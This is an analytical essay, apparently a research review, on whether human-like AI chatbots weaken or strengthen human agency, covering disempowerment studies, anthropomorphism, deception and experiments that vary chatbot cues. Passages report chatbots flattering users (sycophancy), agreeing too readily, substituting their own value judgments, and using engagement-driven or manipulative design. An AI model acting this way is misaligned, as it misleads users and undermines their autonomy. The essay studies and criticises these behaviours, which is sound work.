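# Does Human-Like AI Weaken or Strengthen Human Agency? The Arguments and the Evidence

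## What the question asks, and what "human-like" and "agency" mean

Human-like AI is software whose language, voice, look or behaviour resembles a person's. The most common kind is the chatbot, which answers typed or spoken messages in fluent prose. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that more than a billion people now use one every week. Some researchers think the resemblance misleads people and makes them dependent. Others think it lets a machine teach, coach and support people in ways that a search box cannot. They disagree about its effect on human agency, which roughly means people's power to run their own lives.

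Suppose a 23-year-old woman is retaking a school mathematics exam and studies geometry with a chatbot on weekday evenings. She has told it not to give her solutions, so when she can't finish a proof, it asks which angles she already knows to be equal, and she finds the next step herself. Later the same night, she pastes in a message from her boyfriend and asks the chatbot what to reply. It writes a reply and suggests waiting a few hours before sending it, and she copies the reply word for word. The model and its friendly tone are the same in both conversations. By spring she can do proofs alone, but she may have no idea how to tell her boyfriend that she is angry.

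Research on real users has found cases close to both the scripting and the coaching. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. It found people who asked for romantic messages over fifty to a hundred exchanges and received exact wording, emojis and sending times. Some users who had sent AI-drafted messages regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes an interview with an American business owner, given the pseudonym Rhonda, who used chatbots for work, health and personal relationships. She credited them with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. A verdict on human-like AI has to cover both kinds of use, and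 may well be different for each.

### Four parts of agency

Agency is the capacity to form one's own aims, make judgments on adequate information, and act on those aims and judgments, now and later. Autonomy, or self-government, is the part of agency that concerns whether a person's beliefs, values and choices are her own. Scholars use both words in several ways. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, a test of how far chatbots support their users' agency, define agency as the capacity to "willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment", and concede that every definition remains contentious. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe each agent by a profile of capacities, such as having goals, planning and learning from feedback, rather than seek a canonical definition. Each capacity comes in degrees. Their approach suits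 the question because a tool can raise one capacity while lowering another, which a single score would hide.

Sharma and colleagues supply three of the parts of agency that matter for chatbots. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that his beliefs are inaccurate, his value judgments are not authentically his, or his actions do not fit his values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead him to believe the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. He might instead know the facts but, under pressure he does not notice, come to rank economic need above the forest against his own convictions. Or he might know the facts and care about the forest but, short of time, let a chatbot draft a public comment that misstates his position.

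The fourth part of agency is lasting ability, meaning what a person can do once the AI is gone. Sharma and colleagues deliberately leave it out because their definition concerns what happens to someone in a given situation. They argue that losing a skill need not disempower anybody. On their view, a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but owns a GPS receiver is no worse off. They make an exception for skills that people need in order to see the world accurately, judge for themselves or act on their values. That exception is wide enough to include checking a doubtful claim and telling a partner something difficult. Someone who can do these things only with a chatbot has less agency later on, even if the chatbot helps them get an excellent result now. Lasting ability therefore belongs among the parts of agency, though the GPS example suggests that not every lost skill should count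 as a harm.

On this measure the geometry sessions do well. The woman ends with true beliefs about triangles and an ability she can use in the exam. The messages are harder to judge. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on long conversations with chatbots, separates the final choice to use an AI-written text from control over the action that the text carries out, so the fact that she pressed "send" does not by itself show that she was in charge. If the message expresses something she does not mean, her action does not reflect her values. If she never learns to write one herself, her ability suffers. But if she would have written much the same thing and was merely tired, she has lost very little. Psychologists call handing part of a mental task to an outside tool cognitive offloading. It can leave a person's aims untouched, as when a passenger in a driverless taxi, an example from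 Chai and Railton, names the destination and leaves every turn to the car.

People can feel more capable without being more capable. In spring 2025, Beacock, who works at Google's Jigsaw unit, and colleagues followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Participants often reported gains in getting tasks done, thinking clearly, handling emotions and dealing with other people, but fewer felt better able to deal with institutions. Some also had doubts. Travis, who welcomed the help with data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried about "getting dumb". The researchers warn that the immediate boost may not turn into long-term capacity. They had no comparison group, and they recruited people who already used chatbots every day and so were the least likely to have found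 them useless. The interviews are good evidence of why people keep using chatbots, but they cannot show whether those people can now do more.

### Manner, capability and the eye of the user

"Human-like" can describe how a system presents itself or what it can do. A chatbot that has a name, uses the word "I" and expresses sympathy is human-like in manner. Software that finds tumours in scans as well as a radiologist is human-like in capability, though it may have no manner at all. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems built to imitate people, similarly distinguishes form (appearance and style) from content (what the imitated person might say or do). In this report, "human-like AI" means AI that resembles people in manner, unless otherwise stated. Manner and capability are easy to confuse because they tend to improve together. If people trust this year's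 chatbot more than last year's, the reason may be its warmer tone or its greater accuracy.

Neither kind of resemblance shows that a machine has a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) stresses this point and also separates what designers do from what users do. Designers add cues such as names, voices, faces, emotional language and first-person speech. Users attribute human traits to the system, which is called anthropomorphism. People do this readily. In an experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched triangles and circles move about a screen and described a scene of pursuit, conflict and fear. Customers can therefore still treat a product as a person after a company removes its name and face. Olteanu and colleagues note that fluent language can create this impression even where no designer intended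 it, because until recently only people used language.

### Why people respond to machines socially

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of a user's typed sentences and turning them into questions. ELIZA did not understand what users told it, but they still attributed understanding and empathy to it. Researchers have since called this tendency the ELIZA effect.

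Freire and colleagues collect several explanations. One is evolutionary. An animal that mistakes a wind-blown bush for a predator loses little, while one that misses a predator may die, so natural selection favoured minds that see agents too readily. Another is that people ordinarily hear sentences from someone who believes and wants things, and they carry the habit over to a machine that produces similar sentences. Freire and colleagues call this linguistic pareidolia, after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and they doubt that people stop doing it when they know better. For example, when a chatbot invented a figure in some investment advice, an American medical student in the study by Beacock and colleagues demanded to know how it would avoid doing this to him again, even though he said he had never trusted it.

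The evidence that people treat computers in general as social partners is weaker than its fame suggests. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues argued that people apply social rules to computers without thinking. In the classic results, which *Talking body* summarises, people rated a computer more favourably when the experimenters had labelled it a teammate, preferred computers that flattered them, and applied gender stereotypes to machines. But Heyselaar (2023) repeated the original study directly in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, and participants no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. She suggests that the effect may hold only for new technology.

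The effect might then fade for chatbots too as they become ordinary. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that it will hold for language models, partly because they are still new and partly because they give off richer social cues than a desktop computer could. Novelty is a weak reason when a billion people use chatbots weekly, but the cues are a better one. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whom Freire and colleagues discuss, observe that the impression of talking to someone disappears quickly with ELIZA but not with a modern model.

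Part of the difference comes from how developers make chat models. They first train a model on an enormous body of human writing, from which it picks up patterns such as apology, encouragement and small talk. They then tune it, usually by having people rate its answers, training a second model to predict those ratings, and using the predictions as a reward to steer the chatbot towards answers people like. Sharma and colleagues add that companies now also use artificial training examples, generated from written principles, but that human ratings still play a central part. Such ratings can reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. They also mostly record what pleased someone at the time, which may differ from what serves that person a year later. Fluency is another hazard, because fluent text is easier to produce than factual text, as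 the United Nations panel observes, and users often take confident wording as a sign of reliability.

### Three comparisons

Any claim that AI weakens or strengthens agency needs an alternative for comparison. A use of AI undermines a person's agency if it leaves her with falser beliefs, less authentic choices or weaker abilities than the relevant alternative would, and enhances it if it leaves her better informed, freer to choose or more able. Researchers choose that alternative in three ways, and many arguments about human-like AI shift from one to another.

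The simplest study design gives a chatbot to one group and nothing to another. This can show whether access helps or harms overall, which is often what a school or health service needs to know. It can't isolate the effect of human-likeness, because the chatbot provides information and instant replies as well as a friendly manner. The result also depends on what the other group does instead, since the same chatbot may compare well with studying a textbook alone but poorly with a good teacher.

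To isolate the effect of human-like cues, an experimenter must keep the model and task fixed and vary only the cues, such as whether the AI is warm or flat, has a name, or uses voice or text. Of the three comparisons, only this one directly tests whether an AI's human-likeness itself weakens or strengthens agency. But a language model without a name or warmth still converses fluently, so even the "plain" version is fairly human-like. A small difference between versions therefore would not prove that human-likeness hardly matters.

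Comparing coaching with answering is a different kind of comparison, because the experimenter changes what the AI gives the user. Sturgeon and colleagues give an example in which a simulated statistics student notices that adjusted R-squared, a measure of fit that penalises superfluous variables, falls as she adds variables to her model. She asks the chatbot to help her work out why without explaining it directly. Each reply starts with ten points and loses seven for giving the final answer, five for giving a method that requires no thinking from her, and four for asking no guiding questions. One Anthropic model from 2024 scored ten by asking about what the measure penalises and proposing a small experiment with random variables. Another explained the reason outright and scored zero.

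None of those deductions concerns names, voices or warmth. A chatbot can coach or give answers in either a warm or a cold tone, so a result about coaching does not carry over to human-likeness. The woman with the geometry exam switched from coaching to answers within one evening, while the chatbot's manner stayed the same. The score also does not show that anyone learned anything, because one language model played the student and another did the marking.

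Studies of companionship need the same care. A researcher who finds that lonely people feel better after talking to a chatbot has compared AI with no AI. To attribute the benefit to the chatbot's human-like manner, she would also need to compare it with a less human-like chatbot.

### How two expert panels state the problem

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes a section on risks to human autonomy. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations formed its advisory panel. It nests the terms the other way round, with agency as one part of autonomy. The other part is authenticity, which means having values and motives that do not result from manipulation or deception. Agency means having the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Competence, which includes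 understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both. Together, these concepts cover all four parts of agency under different names.

Their concerns range from declining skills to emotional dependence. They cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. They also describe automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. They report mixed evidence on AI companions, which are chatbots people use for emotional closeness. Some researchers link heavy use to more loneliness and dependence, while others find less loneliness or no measurable effect. Because their mandate is emerging risks, they give more space to harms than to benefits, though they mention small-to-moderate improvements in depression from specialist chatbots. They also acknowledge that researchers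 have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's interactions with AI, and too few long-term studies to distinguish temporary adjustments from lasting changes.

The panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 has a wider brief that includes opportunities. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations (2026) released their preliminary assessment on 1 July 2026 and expects a comprehensive one in 2027. The members find that AI companions offer meaningful benefits but carry significant risks of dependency, manipulation and harm in a crisis. They write that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as human contact does, but that systems designed for engagement can reinforce negative emotions and encourage overreliance.

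One cannot simply subtract those risks from those benefits, because short-term relief from loneliness and reliance that builds over months are different outcomes on different timescales. Testing a claim about design for engagement also requires comparing designs. The United Nations panel does not calculate a net effect either. Its members describe the evidence on autonomy as still emerging and made up of snapshots, such as engagement figures, documented harms and case studies, with little on how effects accumulate. Lasting ability is the part of agency that is hardest to measure with such snapshots.

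## Arguments that human-likeness reduces or extends agency

### False beliefs about chatbots

The philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani gives the most direct argument that human-like AI weakens agency in her 2025 article *Anthropomorphism, False Beliefs, and Conversational AIs*. As Freire and colleagues set it out, the argument's empirical premise is that talking with a chatbot is likely to make users falsely believe it has some human attributes, and its philosophical premise is that false beliefs of this kind undermine the user's autonomy. If both premises hold, talking with chatbots is likely to undermine autonomy.

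A year earlier, in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (2024), a prize essay about chatbots that pass for people, Marchegiani had proposed two tests for whether a false belief damages autonomy. Under the intention test, it does if the person needed the truth for her choice to match her intention. Someone who wants to go to Oxford but boards the Cambridge train by mistake fails to do what she meant to do, although nobody forced her. The materiality test comes from medical law, where a doctor must tell a patient whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would take into account. By analogy, a false belief damages autonomy if a reasonable person making the same choice would have wanted to know the truth.

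A common fraud meets both tests. A scammer texts a parent "Hi mum" from an unknown number, claims to be her child with a lost phone, and asks for money. She pays a stranger, believing she is protecting her child. Marchegiani thinks that an undisclosed chatbot does something similar on a small scale. In her example, a user called Smith reports spam through a help chat and patiently answers questions about her use of the site, unaware that software is asking them. Smith is polite because she doesn't want to hurt anyone's feelings, but the chatbot has none. She gives personal details because she assumes a human listener will forget most of them and be discreet about the rest. Marchegiani also cites a sales experiment in which an undisclosed chatbot sold as much as experienced staff, but sales fell by about 80% when customers knew it was a chatbot.

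The sales figure is good evidence that identity mattered to those customers. Smith's politeness is a weaker case, because many people are polite from habit, and for them the action still matches the intention. Her sharing of personal details is a stronger case, because the company may store them for years.

Most people who open a chatbot app know that it is a machine, so the 2024 argument does not apply to openly labelled products, and Marchegiani never meant it to. The 2025 version still applies, because someone can know that she is typing to software and still believe that it understands her, worries about her or will keep a secret.

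Surveys in which most respondents call ChatGPT conscious support Marchegiani less than they seem to, because her premise requires that people believe it, and a survey answer might express something else. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, lists ten attitudes that could lead someone to call a chatbot conscious. A company may market its product as caring while denying on a help page that it is sentient, as the owners of the companion app Replika do. A respondent may give the answer that seems expected, and a fan may say it out of loyalty to an online forum. Some users treat it as true only inside a game. Others accept it as a precaution, without judging it true, because wrongly denying consciousness might do more harm than wrongly granting it. The remaining attitudes involve belief to some degree: half-formed beliefs, beliefs that a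 newcomer would drop on hearing the evidence, biased beliefs that survive the evidence, and two grades of delusion. Conversely, Peters adds, someone who sincerely denies that chatbots feel anything may still feel guilty after insulting one.

Some philosophers think that people who talk to chatbots are normally engaged in make-believe. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but has meaning within the make-believe. It also argues that users can still learn about the world from the output, much as they learn from a scientific instrument. If so, a woman who thanks her chatbot has no more false beliefs than a reader who pities Anna Karenina. Friend and Goffin's *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* describes philosophers who take this as a reason not to worry much about dependency, exploitation and lost autonomy.

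The comparison with novels is limited because fictional characters in novels don't advise readers about their own lives. Roberts, a researcher quoted in Neuroscience News, agrees that people make believe that chatbots are trusted companions, but warns that these characters talk about current affairs and may persuade users of false or unethical things. A user who knows that her chatbot friend is fictional can still believe something false it tells her, such as a claim about her pension.

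The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, poses a dilemma about the supposed benefits of human-like chatbots. Defenders of violent video games used to argue that players know the characters are unreal, so the violence does not carry over into life. If the same is true of chatbots, she argues, lonely users should get little or no comfort from them. If it isn't, users have mistaken objects for people, which is worse. This seems too quick, because people take comfort from films whose characters they know are invented. But that also makes it less reassuring that users know a chatbot is unreal, because a fiction that can comfort people without fooling them can probably make them dependent in the same way.

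Habit may cause much of the harm that Marchegiani attributes to belief. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, warns that people who rely on the habits of human conversation are liable to be misled. It makes sense to shift one's view a little when a friend sounds certain, and a friend's agreement is informative because she might have objected. Chatbots agree too easily and reverse their positions too readily when a user pushes back. A user can mistake that agreement for a second opinion without ever believing that the chatbot is a person. 404 Media reports on a study of manipulative chatbot design whose researchers similarly think that tricks exploiting reciprocity and rapport can work on users who are fully aware that they are talking to software.

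### Which false beliefs matter

Marchegiani accepts that some false beliefs are harmless. A passenger to Oxford who wrongly thinks her train continues to Manchester still gets off where she wanted. Many false beliefs about chatbots are similarly harmless. Someone who vaguely thinks a chatbot enjoys talking about food gets the same recipe as someone who doesn't. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice, while those who credited it with consciousness were not. The study was correlational, but it suggests that overestimating a chatbot's competence changes more decisions than believing it has an inner life.

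Some Replika users are exceptions. Freire and colleagues also discuss posts by users who felt obliged to attend to the chatbot's needs, sometimes ahead of their own. These users would presumably have acted differently if they had known that the chatbot had no needs, so their belief meets both of Marchegiani's tests.

A false belief can also help someone. Peters borrows the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's idea of an epistemically innocent belief, which is an irrational belief that significantly benefits the believer's thinking in a way that no more rational belief available to him would. For example, a bereaved and housebound man who believes that his chatbot understands him may keep telling it about his life, and so better retain his memories and his sense of who he is. Peters does not recommend such beliefs. He thinks that delusions may do far more harm than good, and he does not excuse people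 who could easily cope with the truth but find it less entertaining. Still, such a belief might reduce the man's autonomy in one choice while supporting abilities he needs for all the others.

Marchegiani's argument therefore supports her conclusion for only some of the conversations it covers. The argument applies only when users' choices depend on false beliefs, and a belief in "some human-like attributes" may or may not meet that condition. It is convincing when a user hands over money, secrets or a decision because she thinks the chatbot is someone who cares about her. How much autonomy she loses and what she gains from the same conversation are separate questions.

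### Counterfeit people

The philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett feared more for society than for the individual user. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, he called AI systems that can pass for human "counterfeit people". In the passage that Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reprints, he calls them the most dangerous artifacts in history, capable of destroying "not just economies but human freedom itself". He wanted the law to forbid making them or passing them along, and to hold companies strictly liable, so that they answer for the harm they cause even if no one proves negligence or evil intent.

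Dennett's argument against "counterfeit people" rests partly on an analogy: states punish counterfeiters severely because false money destroys trust, and false people resemble false money. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions finds that the analogy alone leaves out too much of the argument, which also draws on Dennett's theory of mind. People predict and explain one another's behaviour by assuming beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. He thought that people, experts included, would find it almost impossible not to treat anything that talks sensibly as a person. Powerful companies and governments could then use such systems to capture people's attention and exploit their fears, and citizens in that state cannot give the informed consent on which democracy depends. Public Citizen (2023), an American consumer group that used the same phrase in a report, points out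 that the systems need no intentions for this; it is enough if they systematically induce false beliefs.

In *Counterfeit digital persons*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023) takes the danger seriously but doubts several steps in the argument for it. He argues that treating something as if it had beliefs does not force anyone to treat it as a person, and that people have often treated other people as instruments. In his view, counterfeit coins mainly hurt the sovereign, and in many periods they helped trade when gold and silver were scarce. He also does not think that large democracies depend on informed consent, because parties, the press, interest groups and officials make up, imperfectly, for what voters do not know. His main worry is that fear of deception will push governments towards a surveillance society meant to ensure that nobody mistakes a machine for a person.

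These objections weaken Dennett's prediction of collapse more than his case for a rule against impersonation. Three years later, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called for such a rule in the United States in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, arguing that anyone can now fake another person's appearance for almost nothing. But the rule would not apply to most of the chatbots people use, because a friendly assistant that everyone knows to be software is no more a counterfeit than toy money is. It would be a counterfeit only if knowing that it was software made no difference, which Dennett's remark about experts suggests but does not establish.

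### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson objects to AI that is human-like in capability, whatever its manner. The title refers to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine succeeds if a questioner cannot tell its typed answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks that a field that aims to match humans will build substitutes for workers. Employees whom a machine can replace have little leverage in asking for a raise. As more workers lose that leverage, they also lose political influence and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. He calls this a trap because people who have lost their power have difficulty regaining it.

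People are still needed when machines help them do new things. Brynjolfsson calls this augmentation and argues that it also creates more value in the long run than replacing them does. He asks readers to imagine that inventors in ancient Greece had automated all the work of their time. The Greeks would have had pots and tunics without labour, but nothing like modern medicine. He blames incentives for the tendency to replace workers. Engineers like to match human performance, managers find it easier to give an existing job to a machine than to redesign the work, and American tax law favours capital over labour.

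The distinction is less firm than he needs it to be. Software that doubles one translator's output augments her and may put her colleague out of work. In many occupations, the argument also has little to do with how human the software seems. Software that detects tumours can weaken a radiologist's position without having a name or a voice. A human-like manner matters in jobs that consist largely of talking. The sales chatbot in Marchegiani's essay could stand in for experienced staff only while customers thought it was a person. A duty to disclose that a chatbot is not human might therefore protect some workers as well as customers, at least until customers no longer mind dealing with one.

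### How a human-like machine might extend agency

The case for human-like AI starts from the fact that almost everyone already knows how to hold a conversation. A tenant facing eviction may not know the name of the form he needs, so he can't search for it, but he can describe what happened and answer questions. A pupil can admit for the fifth time that she doesn't understand fractions without anyone losing patience. A man ashamed of his drinking may tell a machine what he would not tell a doctor. Each gets closer to something they already wanted to do, which is a gain in agency on nearly any definition if the information is right.

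It is less clear how human-like the machine has to be. The tenant needs one that understands ordinary language, which doesn't require a name or any show of feeling. The pupil and the drinker seem to want one that is as fluent as a person but, unlike a person, doesn't judge them. A chatbot with a full human personality, including disappointment, might put them both off. So the argument from easier access supports human-like language better than it supports human-like emotion. Warmth might help a pupil to come back the next evening, but it might also keep someone else talking until three in the morning.

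Relational accounts of autonomy give emotional support a bigger role. The legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky argued in *Reconceiving Autonomy* (1989) that people become autonomous through relationships with parents, teachers, friends and others who support and guide them, rather than through isolation. Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth argued in *Autonomy, Vulnerability, Recognition, and Justice* (2005) that to run her own life, a person has to trust her own feelings and judgment, respect herself as someone entitled to decide, and think her projects worth pursuing. In their account, she acquires and keeps these attitudes largely because other people treat her as someone who merits them. On this view, people can rely on others for support without losing autonomy, and a person nobody listens to lacks something she needs to govern herself.

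A defender of human-like AI can build on this by arguing that a chatbot might sustain a user's self-trust when nobody else does, if it asks what she thinks and engages with her answer. Rhonda, the business owner who credited chatbots with helping her leave a religious cult, is an example. She said the people around her were abusing her, so more of that kind of company would not have made her freer.

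The argument depends on why relationships matter to autonomy. If they matter because encouragement builds self-trust, then a chatbot can serve the same purpose if it also builds self-trust, as a good book sometimes does. But if recognition by other people is part of what autonomy is, a chatbot cannot supply it, because the user feels recognised without anyone recognising them.

Even as a cause, a chatbot differs from a friend in ways that should matter to a relational theorist. A friend can object, get bored or leave, which is partly why her respect is worth having. *Technological folie à deux* observes that a user who dislikes a chatbot's replies can give it new instructions or start a new conversation. Self-trust that rests on such easy agreement may be misplaced. A company also decides how warm the chatbot is, and it often has a commercial interest in the user's return. Relational accounts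 do not treat every close relationship as good for autonomy, and one that a third party adjusts for profit needs more scrutiny than most.

### Two definitions and the cases that divide them

Whether a given use counts as a loss of agency also depends on the definition. Sharma and colleagues judge disempowerment by whether a person's beliefs are accurate and whether her judgments and actions fit her values. By values they mean deep guiding principles, which they think each person must discover for herself. Under this definition, a chatbot risks disempowering a user when it substitutes its own value judgments for hers, even if its makers meant well.

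Under this definition, empowerment does not depend on how free or successful someone is. A prisoner can be empowered if he understands his position and acts on his own values within it, while a highly effective person can be disempowered if someone manipulated him into his aims. Deference is not necessarily a loss either. Sharma and colleagues say that a doctor creates disempowerment potential by controlling prescriptions and knowing more than the patient. The patient loses something only if the doctor fails to do what the patient considers to be in the patient's own best interest. When they study chatbots, they mostly measure this potential, because a transcript rarely shows a user's deeper values.

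In this account, disempowerment depends on how things turn out for a person, so someone can lose a skill without being disempowered, or be disempowered without losing a skill. An example of the second case is a man who let a chatbot misstate his views on a forest in a comment he could have written himself.

Guest gives skills a more central place. She defines AI broadly, as any relationship in which an artifact appears to do some human mental work, and sorts these relationships into three types. Enhancement is beneficial and teaches new skills, as when practice with an abacus improves mental arithmetic. Replacement is neutral. For example, alarm clocks replaced knocker-uppers, the people who used to wake workers, without taking any skill from the sleepers. Displacement is harmful because it takes away a skill or stops one from forming, and it tends to hide the human labour behind the machine.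 The same object can be a different type for different people. A calculator displaces arithmetic in a child who has not yet learned to add, but does an adult no harm.

Guest's verdict on a calculator depends on who is using it, but she classes chatbots as displacement for both essay writing and companionship regardless of the user. She argues that the user contributes only a prompt and so loses the chance to learn anything substantial. That is true of a student who pastes in an essay question, but not of the woman who finishes a geometry proof herself after a chatbot asks which angles she knows to be equal. Guest also bases her classification partly on the badly paid workers who refine chatbots' output out of the user's sight. Their treatment may well be a serious wrong, but it is not a loss of agency for the user. Under a definition that includes it, a chatbot can count as displacement even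 when its user has gained agency.

Guest would judge the child with the calculator differently from Sharma and colleagues. Her sums are right and she is doing what she wants, so Sharma and colleagues need not find anything wrong today, unless she needs numeracy to see the world accurately. Guest sees a clear case of displacement. But if a practised writer lets a chatbot draft one letter that misstates her opinion, Sharma and colleagues would count a loss, while Guest might not, because the writer's skill is intact.

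*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), a study of autistic people who use ChatGPT, presents a harder case. Some relied on it for support in social situations. They got on well with others but felt deeply alienated, because people seemed to be connecting with an algorithm's performance instead of with them. By the standard of Sharma and colleagues, a user who most wants to keep her job has acted on her values, but one who most wants her friends to know her has not. Guest would probably call this use of ChatGPT displacement. A relational theorist might blame the other people for not accepting these users as they were. Only a test without ChatGPT could show whether users can later manage such exchanges alone.

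### What a net effect requires

Even researchers who agreed on a definition would still have to say what chatbots are better or worse than. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin thinks people should always ask "Compared to what?"

Whether a human-like AI tutor helps pupils can depend on what they would otherwise have used. In an invented example, pupils who revise with a warm, chatty AI tutor and then sit a twenty-question test without it average 12. Similar pupils average 10 after revising from a textbook and 14 after revising with a teacher. In one district, 70% of the pupils would otherwise have used the textbook and 30% would have had the teacher. Their average without the tutor would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 14 = 11.2, so the tutor raises it by 0.8. In a richer district, where the shares are reversed, the average would be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 14 = 12.8, so the same tutor lowers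 it by 0.8.

Suppose that a plain version of the tutor, with no name, jokes or encouragement, produces an average of 13. Compared with that version, the human-like manner lowers the average by a point in both districts, including the one where the tutor as a whole helps. A human-like tutor can therefore help pupils even if its human-likeness makes it less helpful.

Agency has several parts, and there is no agreed way to weigh a truer belief against a weaker skill. Computer scientists have tried to define a common measure, called empowerment. It is the channel capacity between a person's actions and the states that follow, which is roughly the number of different outcomes she can reliably bring about, expressed in bits. If four buttons open four different doors, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If someone rewires them so that two buttons open the same door, she can reach three outcomes and has log₂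 3, or about 1.58 bits. With the original wiring, she still has 2 bits even if a chatbot misleads her about which button opens which door, because the measure does not depend on her beliefs.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises the measure for ignoring people's limited rationality, whether they attain their goals, and how to aggregate across several people. It proposes a replacement that aggregates by explicit axioms and can allow for what people know and expect, which should help with the misled button-presser. But the replacement is deliberately neutral about which goals people have, so it seems unlikely to detect when a chatbot has talked someone into a goal. Sharma and colleagues would regard that as a clear case of disempowerment.

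Whether human-like AI seems to reduce or extend agency can depend as much on the time span as on the baseline. A chatbot that writes a nervous man's messages may get him through the first month of a relationship but leave him unable to handle the first quarrel. Sharma and colleagues add that distortions can compound, because someone who acts on a false belief makes the next choice in circumstances shaped by that belief.

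Longer studies would detect more of this, but researchers would still have to decide which abilities to track. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes "governable dependence" as the goal, rather than maximal independence. This is dependence that people can observe, that suits their role, and that preserves the abilities they still need. For example, a manager who is accountable for a machine's decisions has to be able to contest them, while a taxi passenger can safely forget the route. The framework does not settle which abilities people should keep, which depends on a judgment about what matters in a life or a job.

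Adding up effects across people raises a moral question that better measurement cannot answer. Suppose a companion chatbot steadies nine lonely people and leads a tenth to cut off his family. The average effect might be positive, but anyone who thinks one person should not bear a grave loss for others' modest gains would still object. An AI tutor that helps pupils but weakens their teachers' bargaining power poses a similar problem, with the added difficulty that the gain and the loss are of different kinds.

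Some people also think that deception is wrong even when it does good. Medical ethics, from which Marchegiani takes her materiality test, leans this way: a surgeon who conceals a serious risk wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) go further in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, arguing that people who treat chatbots as equals offend their own dignity, because chatbots lack the moral and rational capacities that respect between persons requires. That would make some conversations wrong even when nobody deceives anyone and nobody suffers, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a user's politeness.

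The narrower principle, that a company must not pass its software off as a person, is easier to defend, and it does not rule out a friendly chatbot. A company can tell pupils that their tutor is a machine without changing its patient, encouraging manner. Researchers would need to run experiments to find out whether pupils would trust it, enjoy it or learn from it as much as before.

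## Experiments that vary how human-like the AI is

Many chatbot trials do not isolate the effect of a human-like manner. One, for instance, compares using the companion app Replika with playing games, so it tests the whole product. The experiments that do isolate it vary quite different features, such as a name and an emoji, how much feeling the chatbot shows, or whether it speaks aloud.

### Names, emojis and sociable talk

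In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first studied what makes a chatbot seem human. In ten countries, 1,100 people chatted in their own languages with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. They all knew it was software, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim human traits. Even so, 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil found it more humanlike (3.98 on average on a five-point scale) than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea (3.29).

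Participants gave other reasons when they could answer in their own words. About a third mentioned how the conversation flowed, a quarter whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and slightly fewer how fast it replied. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul. These shares are rough, because a language model sorted the answers and agreed only moderately well with the human coders, who often disagreed with each other. But the difference between these shares is so large that better coding would hardly close it. This result fits Peters's argument that people can call a chatbot conscious in a survey without holding a belief they would act on.

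The researchers then ran the experiment with 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They varied the chatbot's appearance and sociability independently, creating four versions, so they could measure the effect of each change alone and of both together. The chatbot with a human-like appearance had a human emoji and a name (Alex in English), wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The one without had a robot emoji and gave quick, uniform replies in a neutral style. A sociable chatbot showed warmth and empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while an unsociable one kept to facts and tasks.

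Compared with the plainest version, human-like appearance raised the "humanlike" rating by 0.20 points on the five-point scale, sociability raised it by 0.18, and both together raised it by 0.39, about the sum of the two. Ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe the rise in anthropomorphism as reliable in every country, but in their own figures the combined version had a clear effect only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, and not in Egypt, India or Japan. Indians and Egyptians had already rated the ordinary chatbot highly in the first study, which may have left little room for a rise, but that can't explain the result in Japan.

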